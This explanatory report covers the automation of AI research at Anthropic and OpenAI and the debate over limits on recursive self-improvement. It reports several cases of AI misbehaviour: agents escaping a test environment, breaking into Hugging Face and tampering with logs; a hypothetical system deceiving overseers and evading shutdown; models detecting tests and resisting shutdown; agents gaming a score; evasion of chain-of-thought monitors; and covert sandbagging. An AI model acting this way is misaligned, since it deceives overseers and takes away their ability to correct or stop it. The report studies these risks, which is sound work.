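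The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) explained the calculation in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*. Anthropic took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude rated the level of AI involvement. AI at least collaborated with people in more than 90 percent of the work, but none of the work was fully autonomous.

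This kind of measure can jump suddenly. If AI's part in a task grows from just below the threshold for leading to just above it, the whole task counts toward the 26 percent, even though the work has hardly changed. Many tasks could cross the threshold within a few months of one another, especially after a better model is released. The rise since February is therefore evidence of more delegation, but it does not mean that AI does 26 times as much of the work.

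Both companies also track how often agents finish the jobs that staff give them. On the most open-ended problems, Claude succeeded in 76 percent of Anthropic's sessions in May 2026, up from 26 percent six months earlier. A Claude judge counted a session as a success only if the agent clearly did the job without needing correction. OpenAI also counts jobs that succeeded with help. It says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But by its own figures, people often have to give that direction during the task as well as at the start. They stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

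The most complete handover that Anthropic has described is a safety research project from April 2026, which tested whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. Each attempt was scored by how much of the gap it closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents, which devised and ran every experiment, closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. The agents had perhaps ten times as many working hours as the researchers, so the comparison favours them, though $18,000 is not much for a research result of this size. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

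### Choosing what to work on

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that people still choose the goals. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's six phases of research. The first phase, high-level planning, covers deciding what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources, and it made up a minimal share of the tokens. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because decisions take far fewer words than code. If an agent recommended in one sentence which of two projects to drop, and a researcher accepted without much thought, the planning share would barely change.

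Hiring at Anthropic indirectly supports the companies' account. Wilmers and colleagues found that managers there now put more emphasis on autonomy and judgement when they recruit, and less on technical expertise and the ability to implement. Junior technical staff also make up a smaller share of the company's hires. One would expect both changes if people were handing execution to AI and keeping the decisions about direction.

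*TasteVal* gave every researcher a fixed problem, so it did not test the choice of problem. *IdeaTaste* (2026) comes closer to testing that choice. It gave AI agents a set of papers and asked them to propose research, then compared their proposals with what human researchers went on to publish in 2026 in papers citing the same work. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the agents fell well short of the human community, and using up to 17 times as many agents did not close the gap. The agents were fairly good at finding the general directions people pursued but had more trouble turning them into the specific approaches people took.

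*IdeaTaste* compares AI agents' choices of research ideas with what people did, so an excellent idea that nobody pursued counts as a miss. It shows that the agents choose differently from human researchers, but not necessarily worse. If their choices are worse, people have a good practical reason to keep choosing ideas themselves. If they are only different, delegating the choice would take research in directions people would not have chosen.

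### What staff say about the gains

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people in its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In May METR reviewed how Anthropic had used an earlier staff survey in a risk report, and concluded that the answers provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

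METR (2026) ran its own, more careful survey of 349 technical workers between February and April, including software engineers, academics and company founders. It recruited many of them through the code-sharing site GitHub, university directories and its own contacts, and only about 2 percent of the people it emailed replied. The sample therefore doesn't represent technical workers in general, let alone the staff of the leading AI companies.

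The median survey respondent said that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR asked. For instance, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but makes little difference to the project. On one version of the question, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027.

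Even the estimates of value may be too high. In an early 2025 study, METR found that people overestimated AI's effect on how long their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points. METR's employees, who know about that result, gave lower estimates than any other group in the survey. METR also looked closely at seven people who reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It found public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

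Controlled trials would be more reliable, but they have become harder to run. In February 2026 METR reported that 30 to 50 percent of the developers in its latest trial had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others no longer wanted to take part, even at $50 an hour. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, so it probably underestimated AI's benefit, whereas surveys probably overestimate it.

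### From output to progress

Anthropic's figures vary widely depending on what they measure. Its engineers merged eight times as much code, and its researchers estimated that they produced four times as much work. Yet the company said in its August 2026 risk report that it did not believe its research was moving even twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). OpenAI explains that such gaps arise because, as AI takes over some tasks, the ones that are hardest to automate take up more of researchers' time. Those tasks and the supply of computing power then slow the rest of the work. At Anthropic, human code review has already become a bottleneck.

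Outsiders can check very little of this. METR gained unusual access to Anthropic in the autumn and estimated that the company was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, as Scripps News (2026) reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several other organisations work inside the company and monitor figures like the 26 percent. Independent evaluators would be especially useful because AI systems did much of the measuring. Claude judged the work sessions, the next steps and the level of automation, and OpenAI used an agent to decide whether other agents had succeeded. If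 the graders overlook the same mistakes as the agents they grade, the success rates will be too high.

The figures also measure who did the work, not who had real authority over it. The closest thing to a measure of authority is how often people correct an agent or take over from it. At Anthropic this rate fell steadily for a year, even on the hardest tasks. That may be because Claude is making fewer mistakes or because staff are checking its work less closely.

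## The case for keeping AI from building its successors

Some AI researchers and campaigners want a rule that keeps people in the improvement loop, even if AI systems rarely seem to need correcting. Most of their proposals would still let AI systems write code and run experiments. They want to prevent a closed loop in which AI systems design, train and approve their own successors. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

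1. Automated research produces more than people can follow.
2. Each generation of AI systems shapes the next.
3. Some of the resulting mistakes may be irreversible.
4. Nobody can yet show that a successor is safe.
5. Developers should therefore not let AI systems build their successors without people.

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, gives evidence for the four factual claims. Lermen concludes that researchers should treat automated AI research as a distinct safety problem, which is milder than the fifth step. The calls to stop or limit such research come from other people.

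Researchers can check the claims about volume, influence and proof against present systems, but the claim about irreversible mistakes is a forecast that nobody could test safely. The conclusion also depends on the value judgement that developers should have to show a step is safe before they take it if they might be unable to undo it. Someone who thinks critics should have to show that the step is dangerous could accept all the factual claims and still reject the conclusion.

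### More research than people can read

Lermen imagines 10,000 AI researchers that each produce 1,000 tokens a second, or nearly a trillion a day together. A thousand people reading full time at 250 words a minute would read about 86 million words a day. If a word counts as one token, the AI researchers would write about 10,000 times as much as the people could read. The ratio would pass a million to one after four years if the world's AI computing capacity kept doubling every seven months, as it has since 2022.

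These assumptions are generous. The speed is one that Nvidia reported for a single model, and a company might run its agents much more slowly. But even if the agents produced a hundredth as much, people could read only about 1 percent of their output.

The head of a large laboratory doesn't read every scientist's notes, and one could argue that people overseeing AI research needn't read everything either. Lermen accepts that they would work from summaries, but other AI systems would have to write them, keeping only about one word in 10,000. What people knew about the research would then depend on whether the summarising system was reliable and honest, and building such a system is one of the problems safety research has yet to solve.

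Two other things could weaken the checking. People tend to stop double-checking an automated process once its first results turn out well, a pattern psychologists have documented outside AI. Developers also rely on monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Models don't always write out their real reasoning, and researchers have trained some to reason in strings of numbers instead of words. An AI designing its successor might adopt such a method for efficiency and make the monitors useless.

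The claim about volume is therefore well supported. Its importance depends on how well AI systems can check one another, which the volume figures don't measure.

### How one generation shapes the next

AI systems already shape their successors, since Claude writes most of Anthropic's code and models generate some of the data that later models learn from. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn that a misaligned system (one whose goals differ from those its developers intended) could "poison" the development of the next one. They add that people who stop doing the research lose the expertise they would need to notice the problem. The warning carries some weight because the paper's 22 authors include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark, and prominent academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

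Lermen also expects the generations to follow one another quickly. In a simple model, *C* stands for an AI system's ability to do AI research, and that ability grows in proportion to itself:

d*C*/d*t* = *kC*

If a system that is twice as good at research improves twice as fast, its ability grows exponentially. This model assumes that progress is not limited by shortages of data and chips, slow experiments or increasingly scarce ideas. Exponential growth would also not be new, because AI already improves exponentially. By Lermen's figures, computing power doubles every seven months and better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result every eight months, which together double effective computing power every 3.7 months. The AI systems doing the research would, however, improve with each generation, unlike human researchers.

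Experts disagree about whether this would lead to an intelligence explosion. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found no consensus on whether progress is more likely to accelerate or level off. It warned that new data might not settle the question because the two sides make different assumptions about how AI research works. The case for a rule doesn't depend on an explosion, because a flaw could pass from one model to the next at any pace of progress. Faster progress would mainly leave people less time to find it.

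### Mistakes that people cannot undo

When a model misbehaves today, its developer can restore an earlier version, retrain it or switch it off. Lermen argues that a misaligned system far more capable than people might prevent all three. In one imagined scenario, the system feeds its overseers false data so they underestimate its abilities and overestimate its safety. It then obtains money and rents computers elsewhere, so shutting down one data centre no longer stops it. Later it breaks into rival companies' data centres, secures its own power supply and releases a virus to prevent a coordinated response.

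Lermen says AI systems have already done the early steps separately, including getting around oversight, mining cryptocurrency and copying a model's weights to another server. The later steps need robots and hacking abilities beyond what current systems have. Chan and colleagues describe a real case from 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete hacking tests in isolation. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

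That incident is good evidence that agents can escape a test environment, but OpenAI recovered from it. Irreversibility is the least well supported of the factual claims. People who want a rule usually reply that even a small chance of a permanent mistake is too much when the mistake could affect everyone.

### Why nobody can show that a successor is safe

Lermen argues that automation favours capabilities research over safety research. Researchers can usually score capabilities. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, for example, the best models rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to more than 85 percent by early 2026. A model can't get a high score by pretending to be good at programming. Honesty and willingness to accept correction are harder to score, and researchers still disagree about how to define some of these qualities.

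A successor could also pass a safety test partly because it detected that it was being tested. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, the model mentioned being tested in about 1 percent of transcripts, but internal activity associated with recognising a test appeared in 29 percent. Suppressing that activity made the model misbehave modestly more often.

The contrast between the two kinds of research is not absolute. In the Anthropic safety project of April 2026, Claude agents outperformed two human researchers on a problem that had a score, although the result carried over poorly to full-scale models. AI might help produce the missing safety evidence, and the fourth claim could then stop being true. Taken at face value, the argument supports waiting for that evidence rather than a permanent ban.

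### A ban, a limit or a pause

Campaigners often use the terms "ban", "limit" and "conditional pause" loosely. A ban forbids a step outright, a limit allows work up to some threshold, and a conditional pause stops work until developers meet a stated condition. Suppose a company's agents are ready to train a successor on their own. A ban would forbid this, a limit might allow it if people approved every major change, and a conditional pause would delay it until, for example, independent auditors had accepted a safety test.

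The best-known rule comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed that AI systems should not be able to copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* lists Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao among the signatories. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also applies the rule to creating new systems of similar or greater ability, so a company could not avoid it by calling the result a different model. Developers would have to show through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof that their systems will not break the rule.

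This amounts to a ban on unapproved self-improvement but does not define approval. People approved the A-Evolve-Training run and set its limits, but did not approve the individual changes it made over four rounds. If approving a run is enough, the rule allows long closed loops. If every change needs approval, people will soon be approving changes they can't understand, which is the problem the rule was meant to solve. The requirement for human "assistance" may help, because people who do part of the work are more likely to keep the skills to judge the rest.

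In September 2026 the demand moved from scientists' meetings to the United Nations. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, wrote in an open letter that voluntary self-regulation by AI companies was "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). He also warned of "irreversible change" affecting future generations, as Jamaica Observer's *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI* (2026) reported.

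Ten days later, three non-profit organisations that work on AI governance (CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect) issued a joint statement during the UN General Assembly. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) asks governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". Companies now set and judge their own limits, and the signatories want governments to turn these into a common threshold that independent experts verify. They also want:

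- an independent authority with the power to enforce safety requirements, including for models that companies use only internally
- auditors who choose what to test and can publish what they find
- prompt public reporting of serious incidents, and an international capacity to respond that includes ways to shut systems down.

By 28 September, 22 organisations had signed. The limit has an end condition, but the signatories do not specify the threshold or what would count as doing it safely.

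One of the 22 was the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US-based organisation that campaigns on AI risk. In a separate statement, *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), its policy director, Mark Brakel, urged countries to press companies to limit self-improvement immediately, until researchers work out how to make it safe. He also called for investment in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China.

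By November the Future of Life Institute was demanding more. In its *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), its president, Anthony Aguirre, said Anthropic should "immediately stop the drive for RSI" and push for binding laws requiring its competitors to do the same. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, accused the company of warning about self-improvement in public while presenting it to investors as a competitive advantage. Aguirre and Tegmark also signed an open statement against Anthropic, along with the author Steven Pinker and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI. The line the institute quotes from the statement is about Anthropic's political influence and technological dominance, so signing it does not necessarily mean supporting a particular rule on self-improvement.

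Aguirre's demand would stop the work and includes no condition for restarting it, so it is closer to a ban. Its scope also depends on where ordinary AI assistance ends. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out that developers have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next.

Other proposals are broader or more flexible. More than sixty organisations and experts have called for a moratorium on all frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider capping how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period. They warn that a government could abuse this power by slowing every company except one it favours.

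### What 25 researchers said

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives some idea of how widely AI researchers share these concerns. Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, and nine were academics, mostly doctoral students. The rest came from other companies and non-profits.

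Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen worried that it would amplify the other risks, and 17 that AI would advance faster than institutions could respond. But 16 also expressed doubts about explosive growth, including some who thought the risk serious. Only two clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Interviewees said this was partly because company staff had watched models repeatedly beat expectations. They also said that people who already believe in such a path are more likely to join these companies, and that the companies have a financial interest in exaggerating.

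The interviewees were divided about red lines, meaning limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments. Some were asked specifically about the Beijing rule. A precise threshold, such as a benchmark score, is easy to enforce but may have little to do with the danger, while a phrase like "autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger but is hard to measure. Timing is also difficult, because a line drawn too early could block useful work and one drawn too late would be useless. Almost all the interviewees favoured transparency measures, such as requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research.

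The sample was small and not random, and people who already took the subject seriously were probably more likely to agree to an interview. The interviews also predate most of the delegation that Anthropic and OpenAI have reported. The interviews are better evidence of the reasons researchers give than of how many hold each view. They don't establish Aguirre's claim that "most experts" expect people to lose control of AI systems that improve themselves.

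### Rivals who ignore the rule

One objection to limits on AI building its successors is that they bind only the developers who accept them. If a careful company keeps people involved in AI development and this slows it down, a less careful rival may fully automate the process first. The world would then face the same danger from a worse developer, and the careful company would have less influence over what happened next. This objection is hard to answer because someone can accept all the factual claims in the case for limits and still doubt that restraint by some developers would prevent the outcome.

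Supporters of a rule reply that this is a reason to bind everyone. Aguirre wants legislation that covers Anthropic's competitors, and IDAIS proposed in 2024 that countries should have access to global markets only if an international audit finds that their regulations meet common standards. A law could deal with rival companies in one country, but rival states would need a way to check on each other. Severin Field, who conducted the interviews, thinks any international limit would be practically unenforceable without one. Field writes in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026) that such verification is possible, but that the technical infrastructure does not yet exist at scale.

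## The case for delegating AI research step by step

The companies that delegate the most AI research accept much of the case against it. Anthropic says that full self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control of AI systems, and OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to reach it safely. Both still plan to hand over more of the work in stages, strengthening supervision as they go. They argue that AI research could bring large benefits in science and medicine, that safety research can't keep up unless AI does much of it too, and that careful developers can do more good at the front of the field than behind it. Both companies earn money from better models, so they have an interest in these conclusions, though that doesn't make the arguments wrong.

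### Benefits in science and medicine

In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compare AI with electricity. They credit electrification with part of the 23-year rise in average lifespan during the twentieth century, because it made many advances in healthcare and sanitation possible. Anthropic expects that an AI system able to do AI research could apply the same skills to the rest of science.

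Anthropic also concedes that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use. Suppose a drug takes five years to discover and ten years to test. If AI cut discovery to a week, patients would wait about ten years instead of fifteen. That is a real gain, but much smaller than the speedup in discovery.

The benefits also don't clearly depend on AI building its successors. Anthropic expects major changes in the world even if models never improve beyond their present abilities, because most of the economy has barely begun to use them. OpenAI similarly says that the benefits are a reason to automate research but do not mean that rapid self-improvement is desirable. The benefits are therefore a good argument for developing capable AI but a weak one for developing it quickly.

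### Why safety research would need automating too

The argument about safety research is more closely tied to delegation and concerns alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) worries about a future in which AI does the work of making systems more capable while safety research still depends on "slow, scarce humans". If AI made capability research ten times as fast and safety research stayed at its present speed, safety researchers would have about five weeks to deal with a year's worth of new capabilities. Carlsmith makes an exception for the case where making the systems safe doesn't take much work.

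OpenAI had a plan of this kind in 2023. AXRP's podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever that gave itself four years to build a trustworthy, human-level AI alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem. Leike now pursues the idea at Anthropic, and OpenAI still holds to it. Altman and Pachocki write that OpenAI will need AI systems working alongside its researchers to make enough progress on alignment.

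Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, adds that safety and capability have tended to advance together. Training on human feedback, for example, made early chatbots both useful and better behaved, and developers could monitor chains of thought only once models reasoned in words. If this pattern continues, a company that stopped improving its models would miss some safety discoveries. But Pachocki considers defence the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models. He expects people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure computer systems, stop rogue agents as they act and protect against dangers such as engineered pathogens.

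These arguments mostly assume that capability research will keep accelerating. If it slowed down, human safety researchers would have more time, and there would be fewer dangerous systems to defend against. Pachocki recognises this. His essay supports handing safety research to AI, but he also wants companies to strengthen safety work, keep people in the loop and slow down where necessary. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share safety standards.

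### Careful developers at the front

Anthropic says it would welcome a slowdown that gave the world more time, but it shares the worry that less cautious rivals would use one to catch up. It expects it would pause if its rivals verifiably did the same. It argues that a pause by one company alone would mainly change which company led. Pachocki gives a similar reason for OpenAI's work on self-improvement, saying the company sees this work as the only way to stay at the frontier.

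A leading developer can also study new problems before anyone else encounters them. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this in 2025. An auditing agent put each new model in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it could prevent by harming people, and another model judged how it behaved. Early models often did badly, but after Anthropic added training data aimed at the problem, this kind of misbehaviour fell to almost zero. Anthropic also found a dataset that was making Claude Opus 4.5 suspect it was being tested. Removing the data made the model less suspicious and better behaved, which suggests that the improvement didn't come only from the model recognising the tests. Later tests of Claude Mythos Preview showed that Anthropic had not eliminated such suspicions for good.

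OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in is another example. For two weeks, the company paused reinforcement learning on the models it planned to release while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. In August 2026 it restricted work on its Astra models after early evidence that they might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, the computing power allocated to those models fell by a further 59 percent, but about 85 percent of the freed capacity went to other models. The restriction made work on the most worrying models safer, but it barely reduced the total amount of training and experimentation that OpenAI measured.

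Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison quotes, thinks a leading company that wants to slow self-improvement should stop using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it, the opposite of what Anthropic does. Howard says the frontier would then stop advancing by definition, but a rival could use the model to build a better one. His concern about power is harder to dismiss. In June 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Fable 5 would, without telling users, give less effective help with frontier AI development, while its own staff kept using its top model for such work. It withdrew the policy after researchers protested. People who accept the argument for careful leaders have to trust the leaders' judgement about who gets to use the technology, as well as their technical skill.

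### The April 2026 experiment

The argument for automating safety research also depends on whether AI can do the research. An early test is the April 2026 project in which Claude agents studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for a future AI system more capable than people.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains how the project measured success. The floor, *F*, is the weak model's own score on a task. The ceiling, *C*, is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the strong model scores *S* after learning only from the weak model's answers, the share of the gap recovered is:

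(*S* − *F*) / (*C* − *F*)

Suppose the floor is 60 percent and the ceiling is 80 percent. The two human researchers recovered 23 percent of the gap, which in this example would mean a training method that gets the strong model to 64.6 percent. The agents recovered 97 percent, which would mean getting it to 79.4 percent.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The two researchers spent their seven days tuning four methods from earlier work. The agents, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, worked in parallel for five days, for a total of 800 hours and at a cost of about $18,000. They could not see the correct answers but could send predictions to a server for scoring. They shared findings and code, and decided for themselves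 what to try next.

One of the agents' unusual ideas was to compare each label from the weak model with how the strong model internally grouped similar examples, then train the strong model on only the half of the data where the two matched best. This method recovered 75 percent of the gap.

People chose the problem and the scoring, and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using tools that inspect a model's internals. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still did almost three times as well as the researchers. Closer direction made the results worse, because agents that had to follow a fixed workflow couldn't try an idea in a test that used little compute before committing to full training.

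The agents worked for more hours than the human researchers and had other advantages that make the comparison uneven. The researchers only tuned existing methods, while the agents could start from those methods and invent new ones. The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked, so some of their success may have come from fitting that particular test. They sometimes gamed the score, and the researchers disqualified the attempts they caught.

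Results on other tasks were mixed. The agents' best method recovered 94 percent of the gap in mathematics and 47 percent in coding, about twice the human result for coding. Their second-best method recovered 75 percent in mathematics but made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's normal training systems, the score rose by only half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect that their way of getting the model's own preferences was too simple, and they tested only one idea. Still, the agents' methods tended to exploit features of the models and data the agents had worked with.

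Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, since it has a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack. The experiment shows that agents can search for safety methods cheaply once people have worked out how to score them. If that holds more widely, the hard part of safety research will be evaluating ideas rather than coming up with them.

### A test closer to real training

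In August 2026 a follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the broader task of finding ways to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. The agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the behaviour. The improvements carried over to tests the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

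The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods, giving them up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours that people attempted, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which may have scored well by luck.

The most relevant test for delegation used a weaker model to improve a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. This closed 65 percent of the safety gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released, and went well beyond the April result on Claude Sonnet 4. However, the two models were almost equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on a scale that combines many benchmarks,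 so the result is only weak evidence about supervising a much stronger successor. The researchers also measured only ten behaviours and didn't check whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. The narrower title of another version of the report, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), fits the evidence better.

The same researchers warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability even when AI does the research on both. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because the training run for each took only about half an hour. Some of the more serious failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and researchers would need many such runs to study them, which could limit how much automation speeds up safety research.

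### Who sets the direction

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), of Meta's AI research laboratory, argue that developers should stop aiming for AI that improves itself and instead build AI that is good at doing research with people. They propose creating benchmarks for collaborative skills, such as identifying problems and designing experiments together, and then training models to do well on them, much as developers have done with coding.

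| | April 2026 experiment | Joint research | Autonomous self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | People | People and AI | AI |
| Defining success | People | People and AI | AI |
| Designing and running experiments | AI | People and AI | AI |
| Judging results | An automatic score, with people checking for cheating | People and AI | AI |

In Anthropic's April experiment, people set the direction at the start and then let the agents work largely on their own. Under the joint research that Weston and Foerster propose, AI would help choose the goals, but people would stay involved throughout and so have more chances to change course. Altman and Pachocki's plan is closer to Anthropic's experiment in who sets the direction, since they expect deciding "what is worth doing" to remain a key role for people.

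Weston and Foerster think joint research would be faster as well as safer, because people and AI are currently good at different things. They offer no experiment to support this, and the August study gives some evidence against it. Thirty runs that started from a human researcher's idea did about as well as thirty where the agents chose their own. But those tasks came with benchmarks, so people had already defined success. Human involvement may help more where nobody has defined it.

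The proposal is also less of an alternative in the long run. Weston and Foerster want people to always be a necessary part of decision-making, but they expect AI to surpass people at more and more tasks and the final system to be able to improve itself. They don't explain what would keep people necessary at that point.

### Who judges the safety research

However people and AI divide the work, someone has to decide whether the resulting safety research is right. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this judgement could go badly wrong even if the AIs doing the research are honest. In the plan they examine, people and the current model together estimate how likely the next model is to be scheming, meaning secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If the estimate is low enough, the developer deploys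 the next model, which then helps assess the one after it.

Much of this work has no clear test of success, and people's judgement of it is often unreliable. For example, researchers must decide whether good behaviour in an experiment means a model will behave well when the stakes are real. Training an AI on people's approval makes the problem worse, because it removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. An AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that puts the word "scheming" in the filename of a test for scheming, which could reveal the test to the model being tested.

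Combining the evidence is difficult too. Suppose a scheming model has a 30 percent chance of passing each of ten safety tests. If the tests are independent, it will pass all ten about six times in a million. But if there is a 10 percent chance that all ten tests share a false assumption that makes them miss the scheming, the model has at least a 10 percent chance of passing them all. Agents with the same training are especially likely to share assumptions. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but here an error may not be exposed until a dangerous model has been released.

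Leike replies that people only need to build an AI that they can trust and that is as good as they are at alignment research. They don't have to judge research by a superintelligence. Alignment researchers could understand the AI's work because it would be in their own field, and the AI could then solve the harder problems that follow. Leike adds that researchers can already measure progress in several areas of safety and could have models repeat important results many times.

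This is a good answer for the next few steps, when people can still follow the work. It is weaker at catching shared errors, since a model that repeats its own experiment may repeat its own mistake. Leike also concedes that Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on getting models to do difficult tasks that lack a clear measure of success. And even a trustworthy human-level AI researcher would have to convince people that its much more capable successor was safe.

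The plan also requires supervision to improve as AI does more, but Pachocki reports that reading models' chains of thought, a method OpenAI relies on heavily, is becoming less dependable. Newer models mix their private reasoning with messages to people and other agents, which, unlike that reasoning, developers have to train. The models are also better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more of it without writing it out. Pachocki thinks these problems may be solvable, but he concludes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

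Researchers could test parts of the disagreement before they have to rely on automated safety research. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents records of real research projects that stop before the outcome, then comparing the agents' conclusions with what people later found. They also suggest having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team, with AI help, try to find them.

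## The case that self-improvement will be slow and limited

Some people expect AI to keep helping humans build better AI at something closer to a human pace. Both the campaigners who want to stop AI from building its successors and the companies that want to reach that point in stages think the process could become very fast, but even Anthropic writes that full self-improvement is "not inevitable".

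The arguments for this view are about different things, though people often conflate them. Some are about how quickly models can improve, one is about how quickly society can absorb the results, and another is about who is really doing the improving. A person could accept any one of these arguments and reject the rest.

### Losses in the loop

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that self-improvement is real but won't lead to a sudden takeoff. A takeoff would require models to keep improving themselves, each generation to bring a bigger improvement than the last, and the process to lose no efficiency. Lambert expects friction to undermine all three conditions. He thinks that in hindsight, progress will look more linear than exponential.

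Some of the friction comes from the targets agents work towards. An agent can run many experiments to reduce a model's test loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, but a lower loss doesn't guarantee a more useful model. Lambert says that more than 90 percent of the challenge in post-training is getting the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities. Agents do best at improving a single number, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert also recalls that AutoML, a field that tried to automate model design, caused excitement during his doctorate but never changed his job.

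Adding agents also helps less and less. A researcher who moves from writing code by hand to running three or four agents gains a lot. Some can manage 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day. Lambert expects AI managers to hit the same limit, partly because copies of similar models tend to have similar ideas. The agents in Anthropic's April 2026 experiment had this tendency too, but giving each one a different, vague starting point helped. The problem may therefore be easier to fix than Lambert suggests.

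The last source of friction is company politics. Executives decide which projects get computing power worth billions of dollars, and Lambert doesn't expect them to let an AI system experiment with that much on its own. He concedes that this slows progress only a little, so it is a better reason to expect people to keep some control than to expect slow improvement.

Lambert's broader argument is the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea that the more scientists understand about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. As evidence, Lambert cites a peak in patents per thousand people between 1850 and 1900. This is weak evidence about AI, because technology advanced enormously over the next century.

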